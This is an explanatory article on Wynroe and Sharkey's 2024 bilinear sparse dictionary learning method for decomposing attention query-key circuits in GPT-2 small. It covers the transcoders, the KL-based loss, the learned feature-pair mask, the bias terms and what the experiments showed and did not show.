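# Bilinear sparse dictionary learning for attention query-key circuits (Wynroe and Sharkey, 2024)

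## Why sparse autoencoders did not explain where attention heads look

Bilinear sparse dictionary learning is a method for explaining why a language model's attention heads attend to some words in a text and not others. Keith Wynroe and Lee Sharkey introduced it on 2 July 2024 in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks. They developed it in Sharkey's stream of the winter 2023-24 cohort of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme in which experienced researchers mentor people entering AI safety research. Sharkey was then at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation he had cofounded.

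Wynroe and Sharkey studied three layers of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They trained one small dictionary of features for the query token and another for the key tokens it can attend to, and rebuilt the model's attention closely with an average of 14 to 20 features active in each. Removing more than 99.9% of the possible pairings between the two dictionaries did little damage, though most of those pairings involved features that never activate.

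### What an attention head computes

GPT-2 reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, the model carries a vector called the residual stream, which has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a communication channel that every layer reads from through a linear map and adds its result back to. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, 12 in each of 12 layers.

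An attention head has two separable circuits. The query-key (QK) circuit determines which tokens the head reads from, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head moves from those tokens into the current token's residual stream.

Take the residual stream $x_q$ at the current token and the residual stream $x_k$ at a token the head may look at, which is either an earlier token or the current one. The head multiplies $x_q$ by a weight matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and $x_k$ by another matrix $W_K$ to get a key. Both are short vectors, 64 numbers long in GPT-2 small. Their dot product is the attention score:

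$$s = (W_Q x_q)^T (W_K x_k) = x_q^T W_Q^T W_K x_k$$

The model divides each score by the square root of the head dimension, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out, and then applies the softmax function across all the tokens on offer. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

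These weights are the attention pattern.

The attention score is *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in each of $x_q$ and $x_k$ when the other is fixed. So whether a property of the current token raises or lowers the score, and by how much, depends on what is present at the other token.

A plot of an attention pattern shows where a head looked, but not why. If a head puts nine tenths of its weight on somebody's name, it may have responded to the fact that the token is a name, to its position, or to the word before it, and the plot cannot separate these. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026), a paper on more readable transformer designs, treats the QK circuit as the legible part of attention and the OV circuit as the opaque one, because attention patterns can be plotted. That is a fair description of how easily we can see where a head looks, but much less fair as a description of how well we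 can tell why. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) still write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the field lacks tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Explaining why an attention head looks where it does requires a vocabulary of properties. The raw coordinates of a network do not provide one, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed in small artificial networks that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, which the network represents as a direction in its activation space. A space of 768 dimensions holds at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some directions must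 overlap, and a readout along one of them picks up traces of the others.

This interference does little harm when features are rare, because two overlapping features seldom appear together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) recovers both almost perfectly. But every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

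A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train to undo superposition. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, give the standard form. For an activation vector $x$, the SAE computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D f$$

Here $f$ is a long list of feature activations and $\hat{x}$ is the attempt to rebuild $x$ from them. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction of one feature. The dictionaries that Ge and colleagues trained for GPT-2 small have 24,576 entries, 32 times the width of the residual stream. Training minimises

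$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. When training goes well, at most a few dozen active features account for most of a vector, and a researcher can name a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

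This loss does not depend on how the network later uses $x$, so an SAE can lower it by reconstructing variation that no later component responds to. Shi and colleagues make the general point that the network may not use a feature that people can describe well in words.

### Two obstacles on the way to attention

Wynroe and Sharkey gave two reasons why the obvious approach, training one SAE on a layer's queries and another on its keys, would fall short.

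One reason is that attention scores are bilinear, so they depend on how query features pair with key features. Suppose the query SAE finds two features, "a name is likely to come next" and "this token is a month", and the key SAE finds two more, "this token is a name" and "this token is a number". One head might raise the score by 6 when the first query feature meets a name or the second meets a number, and add nothing for the other combinations. Another head might have the opposite pairings, so that months attend to names. Both heads would yield the same two lists of features, even though they attend to different words. The lists show which concepts a layer works with but not which key features matter to which query features, which is what needs to be explained.

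The other obstacle is what they call attention-irrelevant variance: much of the variation in queries and keys leaves the attention pattern almost untouched. Say a head has three tokens to choose from, with scores (after the division) of 8, 0 and −3. Softmax gives the top token a weight of

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8} + e^{0} + e^{-3}} \approx 0.9996$$

If a head gives three tokens scores of 8, 0 and −3, raising the lowest score to 0 reduces the top token's attention weight only to about 0.9993, which makes no practical difference to the head's behavior. But if the scores are 8, 7 and −3, raising the middle one by the same 3 points cuts the top token's weight from 0.73 to 0.12. A loss that measures squared error in the scores would penalize both changes equally. A loss on the queries and keys themselves is even less directly tied to the attention pattern, and an SAE trained with it uses part of its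 dictionary to represent differences among tokens that the head ignores.

The residual stream also carries information that earlier layers wrote for later ones and that the layer in between doesn't use for attention. Unless the weight matrices of every head in that layer happen to cancel this information, it leaks into the queries and keys, adding more useless variation that an SAE has to reconstruct.

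Wynroe and Sharkey had some evidence of how large this waste is from early runs, which one of them described in a reply under the post. With the loss they eventually chose, 2,400 entries per dictionary were enough to reproduce the attention patterns. When they trained dictionaries in the ordinary way, to reconstruct queries and keys, they needed about 16,000 entries to do comparably well. They had spent little time on the ordinary version and thought it was probably poorly trained, so the gap is better evidence that the waste exists than of how large it is.

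### What dictionary methods offered by mid-2024

Wynroe and Sharkey overstated the gap in earlier work when they wrote in their post that nobody had yet studied the intermediate activations of attention blocks with sparse dictionaries. One research group had already used dictionary features to decompose attention scores in two papers, and another had trained SAEs inside the attention block, on the OV side.

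The way to take a score apart follows directly from bilinearity. Suppose a dictionary has split the residual stream at both tokens into features plus a remainder:

$$x_q = \sum_i f_i d_i + \varepsilon_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j g_j d_j + \varepsilon_k$$

The $d$ are feature directions, $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the activations at the two tokens, and each $\varepsilon$ is the part the dictionary failed to rebuild. Put both sums into the formula for the score and multiply out:

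$$s = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} f_i \, g_j \, \left(d_i^T W_Q^T W_K d_j\right) + \text{terms that contain } \varepsilon_q \text{ or } \varepsilon_k$$

Each term in the double sum corresponds to one feature pair. The bracket is a fixed number for each pair and head, and a researcher can compute it from the weights and the dictionary without running the model. Only $f_i$ and $g_j$ depend on the text. If 50 features are active at each token, the score is the sum of 2,500 contributions, which the researcher can sort by size. Anthropic's later "QK attributions" use the same expansion.

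In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (February 2024), He, Ge and colleagues studied Othello-GPT, a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters that they trained to predict legal moves in Othello. They trained dictionaries on every component that writes into the residual stream. One head in an early layer tends to attend to the opponent's moves, and they broke down its attention score from move 14 to move 13 into contributions from pairs of signals. Some signals were dictionary features, and others came from the position embedding, the vector that encodes where a token stands in the sequence. The largest contributions explained why the head attended to move 13, because they paired signals that move 14 was Black's with signals that move 13 was White's.

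Ge and colleagues, from the same group at Fudan University, applied the expansion to GPT-2 small in May. One of their prompts contains the word "WebM" twice, and they asked how the model predicts the "M" after the second "Web". It uses an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it. The top contributions to the score paired a "Web" feature at the current token with a feature at the first "M" that indicates the previous token was "Web". From this pair, a reader can see the rule the head follows and check it. The results were less clear for another head, which attends to square brackets whatever the current token is. Ge and colleagues traced this mainly to a bias term, so they could not point to a particular feature on the query side.

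Both papers partly overcome the bilinearity obstacle by connecting query-side features to key-side features, but only for one attention score at a time. A single dictionary of 24,576 entries gives about 604 million possible pairs for every head, and Ge and colleagues had no procedure for finding the small subset that determines where a head attends across ordinary text. They picked inputs and read off the leading pairs, and both papers acknowledge that their circuits are specific to certain inputs. Reconstruction errors also complicate the analysis, because an error at either token multiplies with everything at the other. The score formula that Ge and colleagues print omits the resulting terms.

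The expansion also leaves out softmax. He and colleagues acknowledge that a change in any one score shifts the attention pattern across the whole sequence, and that their procedure explains single scores but not their relative strength. In the example with scores of 8, 0 and −3, a feature pair that raised the last score by 3 would rank as a major contributor to that score, but the head's behaviour would barely change. Elhage and colleagues described a related problem in 2021, noting that QK weights are not comparable between different queries and that they saw no clearly right way to normalise them. The dictionaries do not solve this problem, because the Fudan group trained them to reconstruct activations, including all the variation that attention ignores.

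In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied what attention heads output rather than where they look. Their SAEs reconstruct the weighted sums of value vectors from the heads in a layer. Value vectors carry the content a head moves. They trained one SAE for every layer of GPT-2 small. On average, between 3 and 21 features were active, depending on the layer, and they judged about 80% of the features they sampled to be interpretable. To trace an output feature back to its source tokens, they froze the attention pattern, treating the weights the model had computed as constants. The rest of the calculation is then linear, so each source token's contribution is well defined. However, this method takes the attention pattern as given and does not explain it. Kissane and colleagues list QK circuits among the things their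 work leaves unexplained.

Researchers could still use sparse autoencoder features to decide where to look for an explanation. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5 that seem to do the same job, but the output features suggested that one of them specialises in longer matches, where at least two tokens in a row repeat. Kissane and colleagues tested this by hand, replacing a token in real examples of long matches so that only one token still matched. The specialised head's average attention to the expected token dropped from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head still averaged 0.43. The test is convincing, but it took a good guess and a purpose-built edit to learn one fact about one head, and Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small do at least two different things.

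Wynroe and Sharkey objected that, in circuit analysis generally, researchers would identify an important head, then vary the context, observe how its attention changed and try to infer the features involved. Wynroe and Sharkey instead proposed training query and key dictionaries to reproduce the attention pattern, then learning which feature pairs were not needed to reproduce it.

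## How the method learns query features, key features and the pairs that matter

Wynroe and Sharkey trained the two dictionaries in one run and learned which feature pairs matter in another. Each run covers all heads of an attention layer at once.

### Two transcoders for each layer

GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before each attention layer by shifting and rescaling the vector at every token to a standard mean and spread. The heads compute their queries and keys from this normalised vector, which is also the input to both dictionaries. The query dictionary estimates the queries of all the heads in the layer, laid end to end, and the key dictionary does the same for the keys. In GPT-2 small, each output is 12 × 64 = 768 numbers long.

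Wynroe and Sharkey call these networks transcoders because, unlike sparse autoencoders, they output something other than their input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had used transcoders in place of a model's MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. MLP layers are non-linear, and a transcoder breaks their computation into steps that are easier to follow. The computation of queries from the normalised residual stream is already simple, since it is a matrix multiplication plus a bias. Here, the transcoder is used to represent the queries with a small number of active features, which a person can then try to name.

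In the standard form for such networks, the rebuilt query and key for head $h$ are

$$\hat{q}^h = \sum_i f_i \, d_i^h + b^h, \qquad \hat{k}^h = \sum_j g_j \, e_j^h + c^h$$

The encoders compute the activations $f_i$ at the current token and $g_j$ at the token the head may attend to. The decoder vectors $d_i^h$ and $e_j^h$ have 64 entries each, and $b^h$ and $c^h$ are constant biases. All the heads in a layer share the activations, but each head has its own decoder vectors. So a feature such as "this token is a month" is either active or inactive at a token for the whole layer, but its twelve decoder vectors determine what it does in each head, and its importance can vary widely between heads.

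An earlier MATS project took the more conventional approach of training separate autoencoders on the queries and keys of single heads. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, the write-up of that two-week sprint, reports that the query dictionary for one induction head in GPT-2 small had 91 features active on average. On a test sentence, the rebuilt attention pattern put a weight of 0.13 on the token that the head should attend to, compared with 0.63 in the model's own pattern. The write-up reports difficulty in making the GPT-2 dictionaries sparse without ruining their performance, and lists training on the attention pattern as one possible remedy.

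### Training on the attention pattern

Wynroe and Sharkey did train on the attention pattern. Write $A(q, k)$ for the pattern that results from queries $q$ and keys $k$. Their loss for the transcoders has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big[A(q,k) \,\|\, A(\hat q,\hat k)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big[A(q,k) \,\|\, A(q,\hat k)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big[A(q,k) \,\|\, A(\hat q,k)\big] + \lambda \Big(\sum_i \sqrt{f_i} + \sum_j \sqrt{g_j}\Big)$$

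The first term compares the true pattern with the one that the rebuilt queries and keys produce together. The next two are auxiliary terms, each of which pairs one rebuilt side with the model's own queries or keys. The last term is a sparsity penalty. Wynroe and Sharkey do not give the relative weights of the terms or the direction of the KL divergence, so the formula follows the common convention of putting the true distribution first:

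$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r) = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{r_j}$$

This loss is designed to address attention-irrelevant variance. In the earlier example with scores of 8, 0 and −3, an error that raises the lowest score by 3 gives a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. With scores of 8, 7 and −3, the same error on the middle score gives about 1.01. Getting irrelevant scores right therefore barely lowers the loss, and the sparsity penalty discourages the transcoders from using features to do so.

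The loss removes only some kinds of irrelevance. A head may attend strongly to a token but move almost no information from it, and the KL terms still count that attention in full.

The method uses an L0.5 sparsity penalty, which adds up the square roots of the activations, where the standard SAE loss adds up the activations themselves. The standard penalty is 4 for either one feature active at 4 or four features each active at 1. With square roots, the penalty is 2 for the single feature and 4 for the four features, so it favours a few strong features over many weak ones.

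### Why the auxiliary terms are there

The first KL term does nothing to tie the rebuilt queries and keys to the model's real ones. An attention pattern depends only on dot products, and a rotation of the queries and keys together leaves every dot product unchanged. A rotation matrix $R$ satisfies $R^T R = I$, so

$$(Rq)^T (Rk) = q^T R^T R \, k = q^T k$$

Suppose the true query is (1, 0) and the true key is (3, 0), so their dot product is 3. Rotating both by a quarter turn gives (0, 1) and (0, 3), whose dot product is still 3. The transcoders could therefore learn outputs that rotate the queries and keys together by any angle, and these would reproduce the attention pattern perfectly while looking nothing like the model's queries and keys. The auxiliary terms penalize this because the true query (1, 0) and the rotated key (0, 3) have a dot product of 0 instead of 3, which makes the attention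 pattern wrong and raises the loss.

Rotation is one of many transformations that leave a head's attention scores unchanged. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, proves that any invertible matrix $S$ can multiply the query weights without changing the scores, provided that $S^{-T}$, the transpose of its inverse, multiplies the key weights. For example, doubling every query and halving every key has no effect on the scores. For a head with 64-dimensional queries, this leaves 64² = 4,096 degrees of freedom that the scores do not determine. The auxiliary terms also remove this wider freedom, at least if the true queries and keys vary in all 64 dimensions, because each term holds either the queries or the keys at their true values.

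A commenter under the post asked whether Wynroe and Sharkey had tried training without the auxiliary terms. Wynroe replied that runs without the terms still converged, but took longer and ended with slightly worse reconstruction. They had no like-for-like comparison, because they had settled on the terms early and had improved the method since. Wynroe thought that with better tuning one could probably drop the terms.

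One reason to expect this is that the method finds feature pairs using dot products between query and key decoder vectors, which a shared rotation also leaves unchanged. Rotating both dictionaries together would therefore yield the same feature pairs. The remaining purpose Wynroe and Sharkey gave for the terms was to stabilise early training. Both transcoders are poor at that stage, and in the first KL term, each one's errors affect the other's training signal. Pairing each transcoder with the model's own queries or keys gives it a cleaner signal.

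### From two lists of features to a feature map

To connect the query features to the key features, substitute the rebuilt query and key into the attention score. Leaving the biases aside for now, the score in head $h$ is

$$s^h = \sum_i \sum_j f_i \, g_j \, M[i,j,h], \qquad M[i,j,h] = d_i^h \cdot e_j^h$$

The table $M$ is the feature map. Each entry gives the amount that a feature pair adds to one head's score when both features are active at a strength of 1. (The model's division by the square root of 64 is a constant, which the map can absorb.)

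He, Ge and their colleagues applied the same expansion to features of the residual stream, but this version differs in two ways. The decoder vectors are already queries and keys, so the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ don't appear. There are also no error terms, because the sum equals the rebuilt score exactly. Anything the transcoders failed to capture appears as a difference between the rebuilt attention pattern and the true one.

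Wynroe and Sharkey give two reasons why the largest entries in the map may not mark the most important pairs.

The map does not show how strongly features usually fire. An entry of 5 adds only 0.1 to the score if the two features typically activate at 0.1 and 0.2, while an entry of 0.5 adds 6 if they activate at 4 and 3. The scale of an entry is also partly arbitrary. If a transcoder halved a feature's activations and doubled its decoder vectors, it would output the same queries, but every map entry for that feature would double.

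The map also doesn't show whether two features ever occur together. A pair can affect attention only if the key feature is active at the same token as the query feature or an earlier one, so two features may appear in the same text but always in the wrong order. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that a model might save space by giving similar directions to features that never co-occur in the required order, since the overlap would do no harm. Such pairs would have large entries in the map but no effect on attention. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, a later post about connections between features in different layers, quotes Anthropic researchers making a similar point, that features that never activate together can still have large weights between them.

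Small entries also make it harder to tell which pairs matter. A head's queries and keys have only 64 dimensions, so the decoder vectors of several hundred features cannot all be perpendicular to one another. Most pairs will therefore have a non-zero entry, whether or not the head uses them.

### Learning the mask

So Wynroe and Sharkey had a second training run decide which entries to keep. They gave every entry of the map a multiplier, set all the multipliers to 1, and computed attention scores from the masked map:

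$$s^h = \sum_i \sum_j f_i \, \big(M[i,j,h] \cdot m[i,j,h]\big) \, g_j$$

In the post's shorthand, this is `acts_Q @ (M * mask) @ acts_K`. The loss is again the KL divergence between the true attention pattern and the rebuilt one, plus an L0.5 penalty, which now applies to the multipliers instead of the feature activations. Removing an entry lowers the penalty but increases the KL divergence if it distorts the pattern.

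A small example with one head shows what this does. Suppose a single query feature, "a name is likely to come next", is active at the current token. The head can look at two tokens, a name and a comma, and each activates one key feature. All activations are 1. The map entry is 3 for the name feature and 0.1 for the comma feature, so the name gets a weight of

$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3} + e^{0.1}} \approx 0.948$$

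Setting the 0.1 to zero changes this to $e^3/(e^3 + 1) \approx 0.953$. Now add a third key feature that fires only in computer code, with a map entry of 9, and suppose the query feature never fires in a text that contains code. This entry would rank first by size, but the product of the two activations is always zero, so training can delete the entry without changing any score.

| Entry removed | Weight on the name | KL divergence from the original pattern |
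|---|---|---|
| None | 0.948 | 0 |
| 0.1 (comma) | 0.953 | 0.0002 |
| 3 (name) | 0.475 | 0.53 |
| 9 (code, never co-occurs) | 0.948 | 0 |

With a suitable penalty, training removes the 0.1 and the 9 and keeps the 3. The square root helps because its slope gets steeper towards zero, from 0.5 at a multiplier of 1 to 5 at a multiplier of 0.01. Once a multiplier starts to shrink without changing the pattern much, the penalty pushes it towards zero more and more strongly.

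The mask has separate entries for each head, so it can keep a feature pair in one head and remove it from another. Negative entries can also remain, because the KL loss reflects changes to the attention pattern whether a pair lowers a competing token's score or raises the chosen token's score.

The mask can remove a pair of features that never co-occurs in the training text. If the two features co-occur in a text that a user later gives the model, the masked map will be wrong about that text. The mask may also remove rare pairs, because the penalty on a pair's multiplier applies at every training step, while the KL loss counteracts it only on texts where both features are active. A pair that matters once in a million tokens may therefore be removed, even if it determines where the head attends when it occurs.

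The multipliers are also continuous, so training can rescale an entry without removing it. Any reduction lowers the penalty, so an important entry may end up somewhat smaller than the transcoders made it. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* instead uses multipliers of exactly 0 or 1, so a connection that survives keeps its original weight. The hard threshold that produces these values gives no useful gradient, so that method trains with a straight-through estimator, which applies the threshold when it computes the output and ignores it when it computes the gradient.

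### The missing bias term

The formula for the masked score leaves out a term for the interaction between the key features and the bias of the query transcoder. Wynroe and Sharkey say in a footnote that they need this term but omit it for simplicity. A commenter asked how they had implemented the term and why it was necessary, and got no answer in the thread. Wynroe and Sharkey did not publish the derivation that follows, which is reconstructed from the standard attention formula.

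Put the biases back into the rebuilt query and key, and let $t$ stand for the token that the head may look at. The score for that token is

$$\hat q^h \cdot \hat k_t^h = \underbrace{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} f_i \, g_j(t) \, M[i,j,h]}_{\text{query features × key features}} + \underbrace{\sum_j g_j(t) \, (b^h \cdot e_j^h)}_{\text{query bias × key features}} + \underbrace{\sum_i f_i \, (d_i^h \cdot c^h)}_{\text{query features × key bias}} + \underbrace{b^h \cdot c^h}_{\text{bias × bias}}$$

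The last two terms, which contain the key bias $c^h$, do not depend on $t$. They add the same amount to the score of every token on offer. Softmax ignores such a shift, because the common factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_t + \delta}}{\sum_m e^{s_m + \delta}} = \frac{e^{\delta} e^{s_t}}{e^{\delta} \sum_m e^{s_m}} = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

The product of the query bias and the key features varies from token to token, so it stays. This term, shown in the footnote, works like one extra query feature that is active at strength 1 on every token, with $b^h \cdot e_j^h$ as its row of the feature map.

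Without the bias term, the map could not reproduce even the transcoders' own patterns. If the query bias adds 2 to the score of any comma in the example above, the scores become 3 and 2.1, and the name's weight falls from 0.948 to about 0.711. A mask trained without the bias term would start from the wrong pattern and have to distort other entries to compensate.

Published results on transformers' own biases support the cancellation. Morrow obtains the same four terms from a head's own weights and biases and finds that only the query bias affects the softmax output. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, also proved that the key bias is redundant. They trained GPT-2 small from scratch with and without key biases, and the average test losses were 2.9251 and 2.9250. When they replaced the key biases in a trained RoBERTa-large classifier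 with random numbers between −5 and 5, its accuracy on a sentiment task stayed at 96%. Doing the same to the query biases lowered it to 70%.

The query bias can also be interpreted as a head's tendency to attend to certain tokens regardless of the current token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found examples in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. In some heads, the query-side bias interacted with name features on the key side, which suggests a general tendency to attend to names. On a multiple-choice question, other heads had a similar tendency to attend to features that mark a correct answer, and it grew stronger when the context required one. The square-bracket head that Ge and colleagues studied seems to be another example.

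Wynroe and Sharkey do not say whether their mask and its penalty cover this extra row of the map. If not, the method's list of feature pairs omits a head's standing preferences, and anyone explaining the head's attention has to read them separately.

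## What the experiments on GPT-2 small showed, and their limits

Wynroe and Sharkey trained transcoders and masks for layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, counting the first layer as 0. They measured how closely these reproduced the model's attention and how many features and feature pairs this took. The measurements indicate that a few hundred features are enough to reproduce a layer's attention closely. They also read example texts to work out what some of the features represent. The examples suggest that some features have a clear meaning, but Wynroe and Sharkey did not test this by editing any of them.

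### How closely the rebuilt patterns match

Each dictionary had 2,400 entries, and an average of 14 to 20 were active on a token. Before any masking, the score between two tokens in one head is therefore a sum of roughly 200 to 400 contributions from feature pairs.

Wynroe and Sharkey tested the rebuilt attention patterns by substituting them for the layer's own patterns as GPT-2 small ran. They compared the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) and output probabilities with those of the unaltered model. As a baseline, they set the attention pattern to zero, so that the layer's heads moved no information. Relative to this baseline, the rebuilt patterns recovered almost all of the model's performance.

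The baseline is weak, however. Wynroe and Sharkey note that removing the pattern does not harm the model much compared with removing other components. A mediocre pattern may therefore do very little harm too. Removing a layer's attention may do little harm partly because other heads compensate. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) knocked out the three heads in GPT-2 small that do most to predict the right name in one kind of sentence. The right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%, because other heads took over.

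A simple substitute pattern, such as always attending to the first token, would have been a tougher baseline. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that heads in the middle and late layers put an average of 56% of their attention on the first token. This rule would therefore get more than half of that attention right on average, without explaining the rest.

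Wynroe and Sharkey judged the rebuilt attention patterns by eye. On a random web text, the rebuilt pattern for head 0 in layer 6 (L6H0) looked very close to the true one. They saw minor errors where a head spreads its attention over many tokens.

They also reported that the two dictionaries together were smaller, and had fewer active features, than the best ordinary SAEs for the same layers of the residual stream. They did not name those SAEs, but a set from the same MATS cohort allows a rough comparison. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* reports that these SAEs have about 25,000 features each, with averages of 18.8, 49.7 and 53.8 active at layers 2, 6 and 10. The two transcoders have 28 to 40 active features between them, which is fewer than the SAEs have at layers 6 and 10 but not at layer 2. The SAEs' task is also harder, because they must reconstruct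 the whole residual stream, not just the parts that affect one layer's attention.

Wynroe's early dictionaries, trained for ordinary reconstruction of queries and keys, are a closer comparison, though they were probably undertrained. They had about 16,000 entries, nearly seven times the 2,400 in the final dictionaries. Wynroe did not say how many of the 16,000 ever activated, which matters because most of the 2,400 never did.

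### Dead features and the 99.9% figure

Wynroe and Sharkey report that the mask could remove more than 99.9% of the feature map, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000 entries. The full map has 2,400 × 2,400 × 12 = 69.12 million entries, one for each feature pair in each of the 12 heads. (They write the last factor as `d_head`, which normally means the size of a head. That is 64 in GPT-2 small and would give 369 million, so they must have meant the number of heads.)

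Most of this sparsity comes from dead features. An entry that involves a dead feature is always multiplied by zero, so the mask can delete it without changing the result. The live-feature counts in the table below are Wynroe and Sharkey's, and the last two columns are calculated from them by multiplication.

| Layer | Live query features | Live key features | Map entries between live features | Share of the full map |
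|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 | 905,472 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | 482,304 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | 1,509,840 | 2.2% |

About 98% to 99% of the map's entries would have been unused even if the mask had kept them all. The mask cut the remaining 0.5 to 1.5 million entries to some tens of thousands, which is still a large reduction and the one that matters for understanding attention.

Wynroe and Sharkey say in a footnote that dead features inflate the figure, and that sparsity among live features is 80% to 90%. This does not fit their other numbers. If 25,000 to 51,000 entries survive, the mask removed 89% to 98% of the live entries, depending on the layer. The figures might agree if, in the footnote, they counted a feature pair as surviving whenever at least one head keeps it, but they do not say how they counted.

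Researchers usually give a sparse dictionary many more features than the activation space has dimensions, to undo superposition. Here, each live dictionary has fewer features than the 768 dimensions of the residual stream it reads from. Even the query and key features of layer 10 together number only 736. However, the features still have to share the 64 dimensions of a single head.

Few features are live, and 14 to 20 of them are active at a time, so the average live feature fires often. Dividing the number of active features by the number of live ones shows that query features fire on 5% to 14% of tokens on average, and key features on 3% to 8%. The same calculation gives 0.1% to 0.2% for the SAEs in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. That post treats a large number of features that fire on more than 1% of tokens as a sign of a problem, because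 such features are generally hard to interpret.

### Name features in two well-studied heads

To test whether the features mean anything, Wynroe and Sharkey started with behaviour that other researchers had already explained, so that they could not pick an easy case. In the indirect object identification task, the model has to complete a sentence that introduces two people, say Mary and John, and ends with "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads. One of them, L10H0, is a "name mover", which attends to an earlier name and raises the probability that the model predicts it. L10H7 also attends to names but lowers their probability.

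Wynroe and Sharkey looked for the feature pairs in the masked map that explained most of these two heads' attention to names. The same pair ranked first for both heads. They interpreted each feature in the pair from the texts that activate it most strongly. The key feature fires on names, especially on the last token of names that span several tokens, a pattern they found somewhat confusing. The query feature's top examples are places where a name would make sense next, such as after a verb or preposition in a passage about several people, though the feature looked uninterpretable at first. Another query feature, which fires on titles that a name should follow, is also paired with the name key feature.

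The key side of this result is unsurprising, because a pair can only contribute to attention on names if its key feature is active on names. The query side is more informative, because the search for the largest contributor did not require the query features to mark places where a name should come next.

L10H0 responds more strongly to some of the query features that lead to names than to others. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that this might explain why GPT-2 small has several name movers that seem to do the same job. "Moving names" could be several tasks, with different heads specialising in different contexts. Testing this would require comparing the name movers across those contexts.

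The name pair also doesn't explain the main part of the task, which is attending to "Mary" and not "John", because it adds to the scores of both names. Wang and colleagues found that heads in layers 7 and 8 write two signals that steer the name movers away from "John". One identifies the repeated name and the other its position. Normally, the right name's output score was 3.55 higher than the wrong one's. This lead fell to 1.77 when they reversed only the name signal, and to −0.99 when they reversed only the position signal, meaning the model favoured the wrong name. Feature pairs that carry these signals may exist among the tens of thousands in the masked map, but Wynroe and Sharkey do not describe any.

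*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) also gives a more precise explanation of L10H7. The head attends to whichever earlier token the model is about to predict, and lowers that token's probability. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to "love" and lowers its probability, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues checked this against the weights by pairing a query that represents the prediction of one token with keys for every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the matching token got the head's highest score. They then removed the variation in what the head took from every earlier token except the 5% of those tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. This preserved 95.2% of the head's effect on the output.

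A rule that matches individual tokens is more specific than "attend to names when a name is likely". The dictionary has 270 live query features at layer 10, too few for each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens to have its own. It could still represent a token by a combination of features, but then the rule would not be visible in any single pair of query and key features.

### What example texts can and cannot show

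Wynroe and Sharkey also sampled features at random. In one example from layer 10, the query feature fires on prompts to sign up, follow or subscribe, and the key feature fires in similar passages on words that hint at the subject, such as videos or news. They think this would help the model complete "Subscribe to…". In another example from the same layer, the query feature fires on months and the key feature on numbers, perhaps because an earlier number is a reasonable guess for the day of the month.

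Wynroe and Sharkey warn that it is easy to see meaning that isn't there in a list of a feature's top examples, and probably even easier with a pair of lists. For example, a reader who sees a month feature paired with a number feature will almost automatically think of dates, whether or not the model uses the pair that way.

Even the label for a single feature can be wrong. Earlier heads move information into a token's residual stream, so a feature can fire on one token because of information from another. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found this problem in image models by tracing which parts of an image drove a feature's activation. One feature seemed to respond to open mouths, but it also needed the eyes and nose to be present, making it closer to a "roaring face" feature.

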